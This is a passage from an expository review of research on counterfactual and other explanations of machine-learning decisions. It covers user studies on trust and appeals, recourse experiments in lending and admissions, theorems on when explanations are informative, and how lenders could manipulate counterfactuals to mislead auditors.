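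Lee and Chew made this separation in a small clinical experiment, *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023). Seven therapists and ten lay people judged how well stroke patients moved, with help from a model. When the model was right, people did better with explanations (counterfactuals and highlighted features). When it was wrong, both groups followed it too often, but counterfactuals reduced this overreliance by 21% compared with highlighted features. This may be because a counterfactual describes a movement that would have been rated differently, which a therapist can compare with the patient's actual movement. With only 17 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

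In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-Assisted Human Decisions?* (2023), Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai report a larger experiment that used real data about defendants awaiting trial. Their 559 participants estimated the risk of reoffending with help from a model, and some saw DiCE counterfactuals or SHAP values. The two kinds of explanation improved different aspects of people's judgments, but neither improved accuracy, fairness and reliability together. Either method could therefore have looked better if the researchers had measured only one of these.

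### Fewer appeals against a court ruling

The person affected by a decision has a different choice, whether to accept it or fight it. In November 2026, a ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, described an experiment on this choice by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The release doesn't give the title of the underlying paper. The most likely candidate is *Explanation matters*, a 2025 workshop paper on trust in AI-assisted judging, which is listed on Trinity's web page for one of its law professors, *Professor Brian Barry*.

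The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation, so people given an explanation still leaned towards appealing on average.

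This result may be welcome, because appeals cost money and leave people waiting, and somebody who accepts a sound ruling avoids both. People may also be owed an explanation whether or not it changes what they do. According to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, letting people contest a ruling helps correct errors and respects their dignity. An explanation can also respect their dignity, and the Dublin researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Similarly, in earlier experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, people thought an AI judge's rulings were fairer when they were easier to interpret.

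Explanations that discourage appeals can also leave errors uncorrected. Suppose that 1,000 people lose their cases and that 50 of the rulings are wrong. If explanations reduce the share who appeal from 40% to 30%, regardless of merit, courts hear 95 fewer appeals against sound rulings and five fewer against wrong ones. Those five people lose their best chance of getting the ruling corrected. An explanation that helped people recognise a sound ruling could prevent the 95 appeals without preventing the other five.

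The experiment shows little sign of that kind of help. A general explanation of how the AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the recommendation itself. Yet the general explanation contains nothing about whether the particular ruling is right. At best, it gave people reason to think the system is usually right. Most of the effect therefore doesn't seem to require any information about the person's own case.

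The fall in appeals is therefore a danger until somebody shows that it happens mainly when the ruling is sound. Otherwise, a court under pressure could choose explanations because they calm people, and treat the fall in appeals as proof that the explanations worked. A fairer test would give some participants a flawed ruling and an explanation that reveals the flaw, such as a wrong date in the file. A good explanation should make those participants more likely to appeal and the others less likely to.

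We also don't know whether people who imagine being litigants behave like real ones. The Nuffield Foundation's July 2026 review, *AI and justice*, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them. Most of the evaluations it did find measured efficiency and how well the tools performed their tasks.

### Scores that need no people

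Developers of counterfactual methods mostly compare them using automatic scores. Liedeker and colleagues tested whether seven of these scores agree with people's opinions. Three were the sparsity, proximity and closeness scores described earlier. The other four measure how unrelated the changed features are to each other, whether a second classifier agrees with the new label, whether the changed case is nearer to training cases with that label than to other training cases, and how many of the features SHAP ranks as important have changed.

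The team generated counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, and whether a patient has heart disease. They chose 85 with a wide spread of scores: 30 about mushrooms, 30 about obesity and 25 about heart disease. Each of 167 online participants judged 12 of these explanations, so about 24 people rated each one. Participants said whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

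Answers to the five questions mostly rose and fell together. A single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation, so the team averaged the answers into one quality rating. Separate questionnaire items about understanding and satisfaction may therefore largely measure one general impression.

Across all 85 explanations, only the score that compares distances to training cases with different labels correlated significantly with the quality rating. Its correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six scores had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. But pooling the explanations masked larger correlations in opposite directions. For mushrooms, several scores, including sparsity and proximity, correlated negatively with satisfaction and overall quality, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, several correlated positively, between 0.37 and 0.52. For heart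 disease, no correlation was significant.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom explanations and more comprehensive ones for obesity. But the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a low number meant a good rating, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If the team didn't reverse it, people's preferences were the opposite. Either way, a score that correlates with better ratings on one dataset can correlate with worse ratings on another, so a developer can't assume that improving it will please users.

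The team also tried to predict the ratings from combinations of scores, testing all 127 possible combinations with five types of statistical model. The best type, a random forest, did worse on average than guessing the mean rating every time. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three scores and explained a third of the variation. Adding more scores made the predictions worse.

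These failures don't rule out modest relationships, because the study had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset. It had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 but could easily have missed one of 0.3. Prediction models also tend to fail on so few examples, even when a real relationship exists. Individual raters often disagreed with each other, so their average ratings were partly noise, which no score can closely match. Conversely, the team calculated 126 correlations within the three datasets, and about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no real relationships existed. The study still makes it unlikely that any of the seven scores is a good general substitute for asking people.

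Liedeker and colleagues also cite another 2022 experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, which found that people don't always find cases near the training data plausible. In its abstract setting, people learned more from the counterfactuals closest to the original case than from those the software had kept near the training data. People who don't know what normal cases look like gain nothing from seeing a typical one, and its greater distance from the original case may get in the way. Loan applicants know something about incomes and savings, so the result might not apply to them.

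### Which change is smaller, and for whom?

When an explanation serves as advice, proximity is supposed to identify the option that takes the least effort. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 online workers. For each of 20 refused loan applications, each worker chose between two sets of changes that would have secured the loan. The features were income, credit score, type of employment, education and the amount requested.

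The workers chose the option with the better proximity score in 63.81% of cases, and the option favoured by a weighted proximity score in about 36%. The researchers had set the weights by deciding how hard each feature was to change. They used only pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so the 63.81% does not measure how often proximity agrees with people in general. Tossing a coin would have matched either measure half the time. Proximity therefore matched the workers' choices better than the researchers' guesses about difficulty did, but it still favoured the option the workers rejected in more than a third of cases.

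The workers' comments suggest why a fixed set of weights did so badly. One worker considered the credit score the second easiest of the five features to change, and another considered it the hardest. One would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less. Several chose an option only because the alternative required an implausibly large change.

Choudhury and colleagues then ran a two-day study with 41 people and built a model of how a person chooses. It has two stages:

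1. Reject any option that changes a feature by more than this person would accept.
2. Among the rest, choose the one with the smallest personal distance, Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ.

Here rangeᵢ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of feature *i*, and wᵢ is how hard this person finds it to change that feature. To estimate the weights, the researchers showed each person pairs of options and recorded their choices.

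The applicant the lender refused could get the loan with 12.5 more income or 4 more in the bank. If incomes range over 100 and balances over 20, the unweighted distances are 0.125 and 0.2, so the rise in income is the closer change. An applicant on a fixed salary might find income three times as hard to change as savings. The weighted distances would then be 0.375 and 0.2, making the increase in savings closer. If the applicant considered any raise above 10 impossible, the first stage would already have removed the income option.

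This model predicted people's preferred options with 84.37% accuracy. That figure is not directly comparable with the 63.81%, which comes from different people and from pairs chosen so that two measures would give different answers. But the improvement makes sense, because the model used information about each person that ordinary proximity leaves out. A lender using it would have to question every applicant before giving advice.

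It is also easier to predict which option someone will choose than to find out whether they understand the lender's model. An applicant can sensibly prefer saving money to seeking a pay rise without knowing anything about the model's decision boundary. Nobody in the study had to make the changes, so the weights reflect how hard people expected each change to be, which may differ from how hard it would actually be.

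## Do counterfactual explanations help a refused applicant succeed next time?

Carrying out a change is harder than picking it from a list. An applicant who learns that a balance of 8 would have got them the loan has to find another four thousand dollars, avoid damaging the rest of their application while they save, and reapply before the lender changes its model. The applicant can fail at any of these steps even if the counterfactual is true of the classifier.

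Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list four assumptions behind the belief that such explanations make good advice:

- Each change to a feature corresponds to something the applicant can do.
- The training data show which changes are comparable.
- The decision has no bearing on the rest of the applicant's life.
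- The model is stable, has only two outcomes, and is monotonic, which means that moving a feature in the recommended direction never lowers the applicant's chances.

They direct the same criticism at reason codes, which they call "principal reasons".

### What the advice takes for granted

Nobody can simply set their income to a new value. They can change jobs, work more hours or wait for a raise, and each of these may affect other features. Suppose a second lender computes

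score = 0.08 × income + 0.5 × years in current job − 6

and approves anyone who scores zero or above. An applicant with an income of 50 and three years in the job scores −0.5, so the lender tells them that 6.25 more income would have been enough. They find a new job that pays 60. Their score is now 4.8 + 0 − 6 = −1.2, which is worse than before. If they had stayed for six months and got a raise of 4, they would have scored 4.32 + 1.75 − 6 = 0.07 and got the loan. The explanation mentioned only income, so they had no way of knowing that leaving the job would count against them.

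Barocas and colleagues point out that scaling each change by how much the feature varies in the data doesn't measure how hard the change is for a particular person. A parent without childcare may be unable to take on extra shifts to raise their income, even if raises of that size are common in the data.

Lenders also can't see how a change would affect other parts of an applicant's life. Advice to stay longer in a job is poor if the applicant is about to leave for one with better health insurance. A lender could ask about health, family and plans, but applicants would then have to give up privacy to get useful advice. Unlike a lawyer, a lender generally has no duty to act in the interest of the person who provides this information.

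A model that isn't monotonic can give applicants a lower score for going further than the counterfactual advised. It may have learned, for instance, that two to four years in a job is a good sign and five or more a bad one. Lenders also set interest rates. The changes that would get someone an expensive loan may not show them how to get a cheap one, and the lender chooses which loan the counterfactual is about.

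### An experiment with a hidden timetable

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested what happens when the explanation method lacks a fact that matters to the applicant. Participants acted as career counsellors for fictional students who had failed to get a paid internship. Each student's CV rated four skills from zero to five stars, and a logistic regression decided who got an internship.

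Participants read an explanation of the refusal and then chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. Each course added one star to a skill. Their plan had to get the student accepted as early as possible, because the student was struggling to pay the rent and might have to drop out. Participants earned a bonus for each plan that succeeded, and a larger one if it succeeded quickly.

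Neither the model nor the explanation method took the timetable into account. Seven combinations of courses would get the student accepted, and the counterfactual recommended one of them. In the "aligned" condition, the student could complete any of the seven in two semesters. In the "misaligned" condition, the recommended combination took three semesters, and only one of the seven took two.

The first experiment compared a single counterfactual with reason codes, which here listed the three most important skills in order. The second compared reason codes with feature attributions, drawn as bars whose lengths showed how much each skill counted. The third compared reason codes with two counterfactuals shown side by side. In each experiment, every participant used both types of explanation.

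| Experiment | Explanation | Reapplications accepted | Semesters to acceptance, aligned | Semesters to acceptance, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (100 people) | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| Second (100 people) | Feature attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| Third (102 people) | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
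| | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

In the first experiment, acceptance rates did not differ significantly between counterfactuals and reason codes. When the timetable was aligned, counterfactuals led to slightly earlier acceptance (effect size 0.38, where 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large). When it was misaligned, reason codes led to much earlier acceptance (effect size 0.61). Every successful plan took two or three semesters, and the averages for the misaligned timetable imply that roughly nine in ten successful plans took three semesters with a counterfactual, compared with just under half with reason codes.

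Participants' descriptions of their choices suggest why. Most people who saw a counterfactual copied its courses. People shown reason codes more often thought about time, and chose a skill further down the list when courses in the top skill came too late. This strategy could work because the model gave the four skills weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so two courses in the second skill raised the score more than one course in the first.

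Adding amounts to the reason codes did not help. In the second experiment, participants were accepted at similar rates with attributions and with reason codes, but slightly later with attributions when the timetable was misaligned (effect size 0.27). Some participants said they had concentrated on the top skill because its bar was long.

Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by about 16 percentage points (effect size 0.51). But when neither suited the timetable, they delayed acceptance even more than the single counterfactual had (effect size 0.75). The third experiment also had a condition in which one of the two took two semesters and the other took three. Most people picked the quicker one, and the average time to acceptance was 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for reason codes (effect size 0.44). A second option therefore helps if it fits the applicant's circumstances.

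About three quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the other explanation to reason codes. They liked the exact numbers in counterfactuals and found the courses easier to choose with them. One participant in the minority objected that a counterfactual "only shows an example of a successful application" and that other routes might exist. As in the experiments on understanding, people's preferences did not reliably match the explanation that helped them most.

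The researchers partly built the delay into the experiment by choosing timetables on which the recommended courses took three semesters. The experiments therefore show that a true counterfactual can lead people away from a better plan, but not how often this happens. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that the misaligned condition is the more realistic one, since no algorithm has all the information that matters to an applicant. That is true, but an unknown circumstance won't always conflict with the advice.

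The reason codes were also more useful than those in many real letters. They ranked the skills by their actual weights in the model, and an extra star never counted against an applicant. An American lender may instead rank features by how far the applicant falls below the average. It may also write just "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short, according to official guidance quoted by Barocas and colleagues.

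Finally, the semester averages exclude failed reapplications, which matters most in the third experiment, where plans based on reason codes failed more often. A student facing eviction might be better off with a plan that works, even if it takes longer than one that fails.

### Approval without the ability to repay

Suppose 900 of a lender's 1,000 past customers with a savings account repaid their loans, compared with 600 of the 1,000 without one. The lender approves any group in which at least 80% repay, so it refuses people without an account. It can truthfully tell them that they would have got the loan with a savings account. Six hundred of them open an account, put a dollar in it and get their loans. But opening an account doesn't make anyone better able to repay. If they repay at the old rate of 60%, 240 of them default.

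The lender then retrains its model on all 1,600 customers with accounts. Of these, 1,260 (900 + 360) have repaid, just under 79%, so the new model refuses people with accounts too. Applicants still following the old advice have wasted their effort, and the careful savers the lender used to approve can no longer borrow. If the 600 had instead made a change that raised their repayment rate to 90%, the new model would still approve people with accounts.

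In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call a change in the model's decision "acceptance" and a change in the real outcome "improvement". In their example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in but is just as infectious, whereas a vaccination lowers the risk of infection. Counterfactuals can recommend the cough drops because, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledged, they describe only what the model predicts. The causal method of Karimi and colleagues also aims only to change the model's decision and can give the same advice.

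In one simulation by König and colleagues, an employer predicted programming skill from facts such as a person's degree and their activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Both ordinary counterfactuals and the causal method recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code). Almost none of the people who followed this advice became qualified. Other models that were trained on the same data and were about as accurate often refused the people who had followed it.

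Gaming a model isn't always wrong. If an applicant could have repaid all along and the model refused them because of a misleading feature, they do the lender no harm by changing that feature. But the applicant and the lender may not know whether this is true in a given case.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when many people follow the advice and the model is then retrained. Its simulation of college admissions used a model of first-year grades based on real data. After retraining, the acceptance rate among people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or the causal method fell by nearly 80%. The rate did not change for people whose advice aimed at improvement. The researchers had deliberately made superficial changes easier than real ones, so that the first two methods would recommend them. The simulation therefore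 shows that such advice can fail badly, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect at a real college.

Even advice that brings real improvement can stop working. In an invented example from the same paper, an employer's model accepts any group in which at least half the people are qualified. It accepts everyone with a degree, because 55% of them are qualified, and refuses people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, none of whom are qualified. If the refused people get degrees, 18% of them become qualified. This share is lower than among other graduates because they tend to work less independently, which the employer doesn't measure. Once they make up a fifth of the data, only about 43% of people with degrees are qualified, and the retrained model refuses everyone whose main credential is a degree.

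One remedy, which Barocas and colleagues attribute to Wachter and colleagues, is for the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that applicants who make the recommended change will get the loan, even if the model has changed in the meantime. This would protect people who had spent months on the change. But as König and colleagues pointed out in 2022, if the change doesn't make applicants more likely to repay, the lender would be bound to make wrong decisions. In the savings example, it would have to keep lending to people of whom 40% default. An expiry date on the promise would limit the lender's losses and let applicants know how long they have.

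### Better advice

Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that most of these problems come from giving everybody a single standard suggestion. One answer is to offer several. Besides the third experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues, there is some evidence that people find this more practical. *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, 2022) compared the original Wachter method with CARE, which rules out impossible changes and accounts for links between features. Participants rated CARE as more practical, but they saw five suggestions from CARE and only one from the Wachter method, and they always rated CARE first, so the quality of the suggestions may not explain the result.

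Offering applicants more options also reveals more of the model. Anyone who knows that our first lender's decision boundary is a straight line can work out the whole boundary from two counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues expect companies that worry about trade secrets and gaming to resist giving applicants much freedom to explore.

Another answer is to fit the advice to the person. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets people say how hard each feature is to change, how much they would change it, and how many changes they would accept. Forty-one online workers pretended to be refused loan applicants and looked for a plan that satisfied them. Thirty-three chose plans that reflected their own settings, and eight chose the standard plans. Their settings differed widely. For six of the chosen plans, people had marked the loan amount as very easy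 to change, and for nine they had marked it as impossible to change.

The study had no control group, and people who kept looking after the first five plans would tend to choose a later one anyway. The tool did help some people notice oddities in the model. Seven reported strange advice, such as a plan to get the loan by asking for an extra $13.

Choudhury and colleagues offer a more direct comparison. In the second part of their two-day study, people choosing between an option that fitted their personal weights and one that was closer by ordinary proximity picked the personal option 80.2% of the time. The accuracy of their two-stage model is weaker evidence, because it rests on 27 correct predictions out of 32, all from the study they had used to design the model. Both projects provide good evidence that people want different advice, but neither tested whether personal advice leads to more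 approvals.

Interval counterfactuals give a range of values, which could help people who can't meet an exact target. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed 252 people either point or interval counterfactuals for refused loans. The interval group did better on questions about how the system would decide, and was more confident. This is a clearer advantage than Röber and colleagues found with house prices. It may partly arise because people with a range can check whether a new application falls inside it, but an applicant needs to do the same before reapplying. The study didn't test whether people could carry out the changes.

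The improvement-focused method that König and colleagues proposed in 2022 recommends changes only to causes of the real outcome. It also gives a minimum chance of acceptance. If γ is the chance that the action makes the person qualified, and *t* is the predicted chance of being qualified at which the model accepts someone, then

chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ at 0.95 and *t* at 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 0.9. The method did well in the simulations, but the guarantee holds only if the lender knows the causal relationships and still predicts accurately after people have acted on the advice. König and colleagues concede that such causal knowledge is rarely available. The advice also takes more effort to follow. For example, earning a degree is harder than adding commits to GitHub.

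Other researchers have tried to make recommendations that still work if the model changes. A simple way is to add a safety margin. Suppose our first lender becomes stricter and subtracts 6.25 instead of 6. An applicant with an income of 50 who has saved exactly the recommended 8 now scores −0.25 and is refused again, but one with the same income who has saved 9 scores zero and gets the loan. With the margin, the applicant has to save an extra thousand dollars, which is unnecessary if the lender doesn't change its formula.

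König and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary recommendations failed after the data changed over time or between places. They also cite several methods designed to withstand such shifts, but object that these methods overlook shifts that the advice itself causes. In the savings example, no margin would have helped once the lender had learned that having an account meant little.

In 2019, Barocas and colleagues called for data collected on refused applicants over time, including what the successful ones did. None of these experiments collected such data from a real lender. Wang and colleagues trained their model on records from the lending company LendingClub, but their participants only pretended to have been refused. In the other studies, people planned courses for invented students, judged suggestions for an invented person, or imagined refusals of their own. No participant had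 to save money, find a job or apply again. A lender could learn much more by randomly giving refused applicants different explanations and recording who reapplies, who gets approved and who repays.

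## What can a person safely conclude from a correct explanation?

A lender can refuse someone who has done more than its counterfactual advised, even if its model hasn't changed. Suppose the applicant with an income of 50 and a balance of 4 learns that a balance of 8 would have been enough, and saves until their balance is 14. Under our first lender's formula, their score rises from −1 to 1.5 and they get the loan. A rival lender uses the same formula but also subtracts 0.5 for every thousand of balance above 9. At a balance of 14 this penalty is 2.5, so the score is −1 again and the rival refuses them.

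| Balance, with an income of 50 | First lender's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 (refuse) | −1 (refuse) |
| 8 | 0 (approve) | 0 (approve) |
| 9 | 0.25 (approve) | 0.25 (approve) |
| 10 | 0.5 (approve) | 0 (approve) |
| 14 | 1.5 (approve) | −1 (refuse) |

"Raise your balance to 8" is a correct counterfactual for both models, so the applicant can't tell which model the lender uses. Three other kinds of explanation are also the same for both. At the applicant's own values, both models have gradients of 0.08 for income and 0.25 for balance. If the lender compares the applicant with one person who has an income of 60 and a balance of 8, the SHAP values for both models are −0.8 for income and −1.0 for balance. The rule "the lender refuses people with an income of at most 50 and a balance of at most 7" is always true for both. An applicant who received all four explanations still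 wouldn't know whether a balance of 14 would get them the loan.

### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which they first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues turn this problem into a definition. They start with what the recipient already knows about the model, and represent it as a set F of models that the lender might be using. The recipient then narrows the set down twice:

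F_predict = the models in F that give this applicant the score they received

F_explain = the models in F_predict for which the explanation is also correct

If the same set of models seems possible to an applicant before and after an explanation, they have learned nothing from it. Ruling out one or two models doesn't tell them much either. For example, a decision tree's output moves in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An applicant who learns that the gradient is zero at their own inputs can rule out trees that have a step at exactly their own income or balance, but this doesn't tell them how the lender treats anyone else.

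The definition therefore looks at other cases. Draw *n* people at random, and list every combination of outputs that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if

P(F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict) > 0

There must be some chance of drawing a group of people for whom the explanation rules out a combination of outputs that was possible before. The other cases that matter include the same applicant in the future, older and with more savings.

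What an applicant can safely conclude depends on what they already know. Suppose they know that the model is a weighted sum of income and balance, that their score is −1, and that the decision switches at a balance of exactly 8. Another four thousand dollars in the bank then adds one point to the score, so the weight on balance must be 0.25. The applicant can now work out the decision for every balance at an income of 50, and can safely conclude that a balance of 14 would be approved. If they know only that the lender uses one of the two models in the table, the same counterfactual is consistent with both.

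### Which explanations pass

Günther and colleagues prove results for four kinds of explanation, assuming that the software has calculated each explanation exactly and that the lender is honest.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | the gradient is limited in size and can't change faster than a fixed rate |
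| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has at most a fixed depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has at most a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | (informative even for trees of any depth) | nothing further |
| Ordinary counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has at most a fixed depth, or the score can't change faster than a fixed rate and the lender reveals the counterfactual's score |
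| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | (informative even for trees of any depth and all continuous functions) | nothing further |

The proof for ordinary counterfactuals takes three steps:

1. Pick any model that gives the applicant their actual score, and any *n* other people.
2. Write down that model's outputs for those people.
3. Build a new model that gives them the same outputs, gives the applicant the same score, and approves the counterfactual case.

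The third step always works if the model can be a tree of any depth, because such a tree can put each of these cases in its own tiny box. The new model fits the explanation and makes the same decisions about the *n* people as the old one. Since we could have started with any model and almost any group of people, the explanation never rules out a combination on the list.

The third step can fail if the tree's depth is limited. A tree with at most K questions in a row has at most 2^K boxes, and the counterfactual may need a box of its own when the other people have already used them all.

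A limit on how fast the score can change is more useful to the applicant. Suppose the lender advises a balance of 9, says the score there would be 0.25, and guarantees that changing the balance by 1, or a thousand dollars, never changes anyone's score by more than 0.25. The applicant can then conclude that any balance from 8 to 10 is enough at their present income. The guarantee and the conclusion are true of both models in the table. If the lender had advised a balance of 8, where the score is exactly zero, the guarantee would have given no margin.

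If a counterfactual is known to be the nearest, it is informative because everyone closer to the applicant must get the same refusal. But the two lenders' models have the same nearest counterfactual, so it can't show our applicant what happens beyond 8. Most software also can't certify that it has found the nearest case. According to *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), finding the smallest change that flips a decision is one of several explanation problems that are NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is reliably fast on large cases. The problem is manageable for some restricted models, and the integer programs of Ustun and colleagues solve it for weighted sums. If the software looks only for the smallest change to a *single* feature, as in "raise your balance to 8", the result is again uninformative, because the search covers only people who match the applicant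 in every other respect, and a randomly drawn person practically never does.

Gradients fail for a different reason. If we add 0.01 × sin(1000 × balance) to the first lender's formula, no score changes by more than 0.01, so almost every decision stays the same. But the gradient for balance can now be anything from −9.75 to 10.25, depending on the applicant's exact balance. The gradient is correct, but it can't be used to predict the effect of an extra thousand dollars.

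Although SHAP draws on cases far from the applicant, it is less safe than it looks. SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can give everyone else any scores and offset them elsewhere to keep the average the same, leaving the applicant's SHAP values unchanged. Even a model that simply adds up one curve per feature, the kind SHAP describes best, can be too complex for the applicant to infer how it scores other people. The SHAP values show how high each curve is at the applicant's own feature value, relative to the curve's average, but not its shape.

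Collecting more explanations doesn't help, even when many people pool theirs, because each one determines the model's behaviour only on a part of the feature space that can be arbitrarily small. The exception is overlapping anchors, because two rules that don't always hold can combine into one that does.

### How much the theorems prove

The word "uninformative" covers more explanations here than it would in ordinary speech. Suppose the lender offers an anchor stating that it refuses 95% of the people who fit some rule. Most of us would say that someone who fits the rule has learned a good deal. Under the definition, the anchor is still uninformative for trees of any depth, because the exceptions could include any particular people we ask about. Günther and colleagues require conclusions to be certain and leave probable ones for later research. An ordinary counterfactual is less informative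 than the anchor even if probable conclusions count, since nobody can derive a percentage from a single approved case.

But the definition can count an explanation as informative even when the applicant couldn't do anything with the information. A tree with a depth of ten has up to 1,024 boxes. Before the explanation, a tree of this depth could fit some awkward pattern of decisions on 1,023 other cases. Afterwards, it is guaranteed to fit such a pattern on only 1,022, and this difference is enough to make the counterfactual informative. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

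The proofs also assume features that vary continuously, so that two people never have the same value. Real credit files contain many yes-or-no entries that thousands of people share. With such entries, SHAP could support a safe conclusion in some cases, because the people who share a value with the applicant would no longer be a negligible group. A counterfactual would benefit little, because it would still guarantee approval only for people who match the changed case in every feature.

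### Would a real lender use such a model?

The rival model's penalty on savings looks contrived. A bank has no reason to reject people for having savings, its developers test the model before using it, and many training methods favour simple patterns over irregular ones. One could therefore argue that the theorems concern models nobody would deploy.

In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues agree that a bank is unlikely to choose such an odd model, but argue that the applicant can't assume this. They used standard software and public Californian census records to train two models to predict whether people had a high income. The first, a decision tree with a depth of ten, behaved as most people would expect for people similar to the one they examined. The second, a random forest of 20 trees, produced a counterfactual that stopped working if the person worked even more hours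 than it suggested. The researchers chose these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often this happens. But unintended behaviour also appeared in the pneumonia models, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

The reply would help an applicant only if they knew something specific about the model. For example, the lender could guarantee that neither a higher income nor a higher balance ever lowers a score. The applicant could then conclude that an income of at least 50 and a balance of at least 8 will always be enough, and the rival couldn't truthfully give the same guarantee. Knowing that the model is a random forest wouldn't help, because a random forest can be very jagged, and neither would knowing that it has a good accuracy rate. The lender could also make a narrower promise, that a balance above 8 works if everything else stays exactly the same, which it rarely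 does in practice. Günther and colleagues prove that this promise doesn't make the counterfactual informative.

### Earlier warnings

Researchers had been finding symptoms of this problem for years before anyone stated it in general terms. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists didn't expect the numbers themselves to match, but they were bothered when explanations had different top features, ranked them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the decision.

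The team then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. One of their measures was

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

and a stricter one, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. Disagreement was as strong or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression, and stronger on credit data with 20 features than on criminal records with seven. It wasn't universal. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches of the image almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels. When the team showed about 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such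 as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. For our first lender, the gradient ranks balance above income, while SHAP can rank income first, depending on the comparison group. They measure different things about the same formula. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something to control, by training models so that their explanations agree more. This spares the user a confusing choice, but all the explanations of our two lenders' models agree with each other, and the applicant still can't tell the models apart.

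A lender can also exploit the gap. Many counterfactual searches can get stuck before they reach the nearest case, as one did in the two-unit network. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained networks to make use of this, each paired with a small hidden change to the features. The search found a demanding counterfactual from a person's real data, but a much easier one when the hidden change was added. In one of their examples, shifting a man's age by half a year was enough. A dishonest lender could show an auditor counterfactuals that are equally demanding for men and women, then add the hidden change only for men.

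In a model that predicted violent crime in American communities, the average distance to a counterfactual was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for other communities, so the model looked fair. With the hidden change, the distance for the other communities fell to 1.8. Across two datasets and four search methods, the change made the favoured group's counterfactuals between 1.8 and 20.1 times closer. An auditor could learn little from the model's accuracy, since the largest drop was from 81.2% to 77.9%.

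Every counterfactual in the rigged audit was true of the model. The attack assumes that the lender knows which search the auditor will use, and starting the search from a randomly shifted point removed most of the advantage. A search guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual would fully expose the attack, and Slack and colleagues call for methods with that guarantee.

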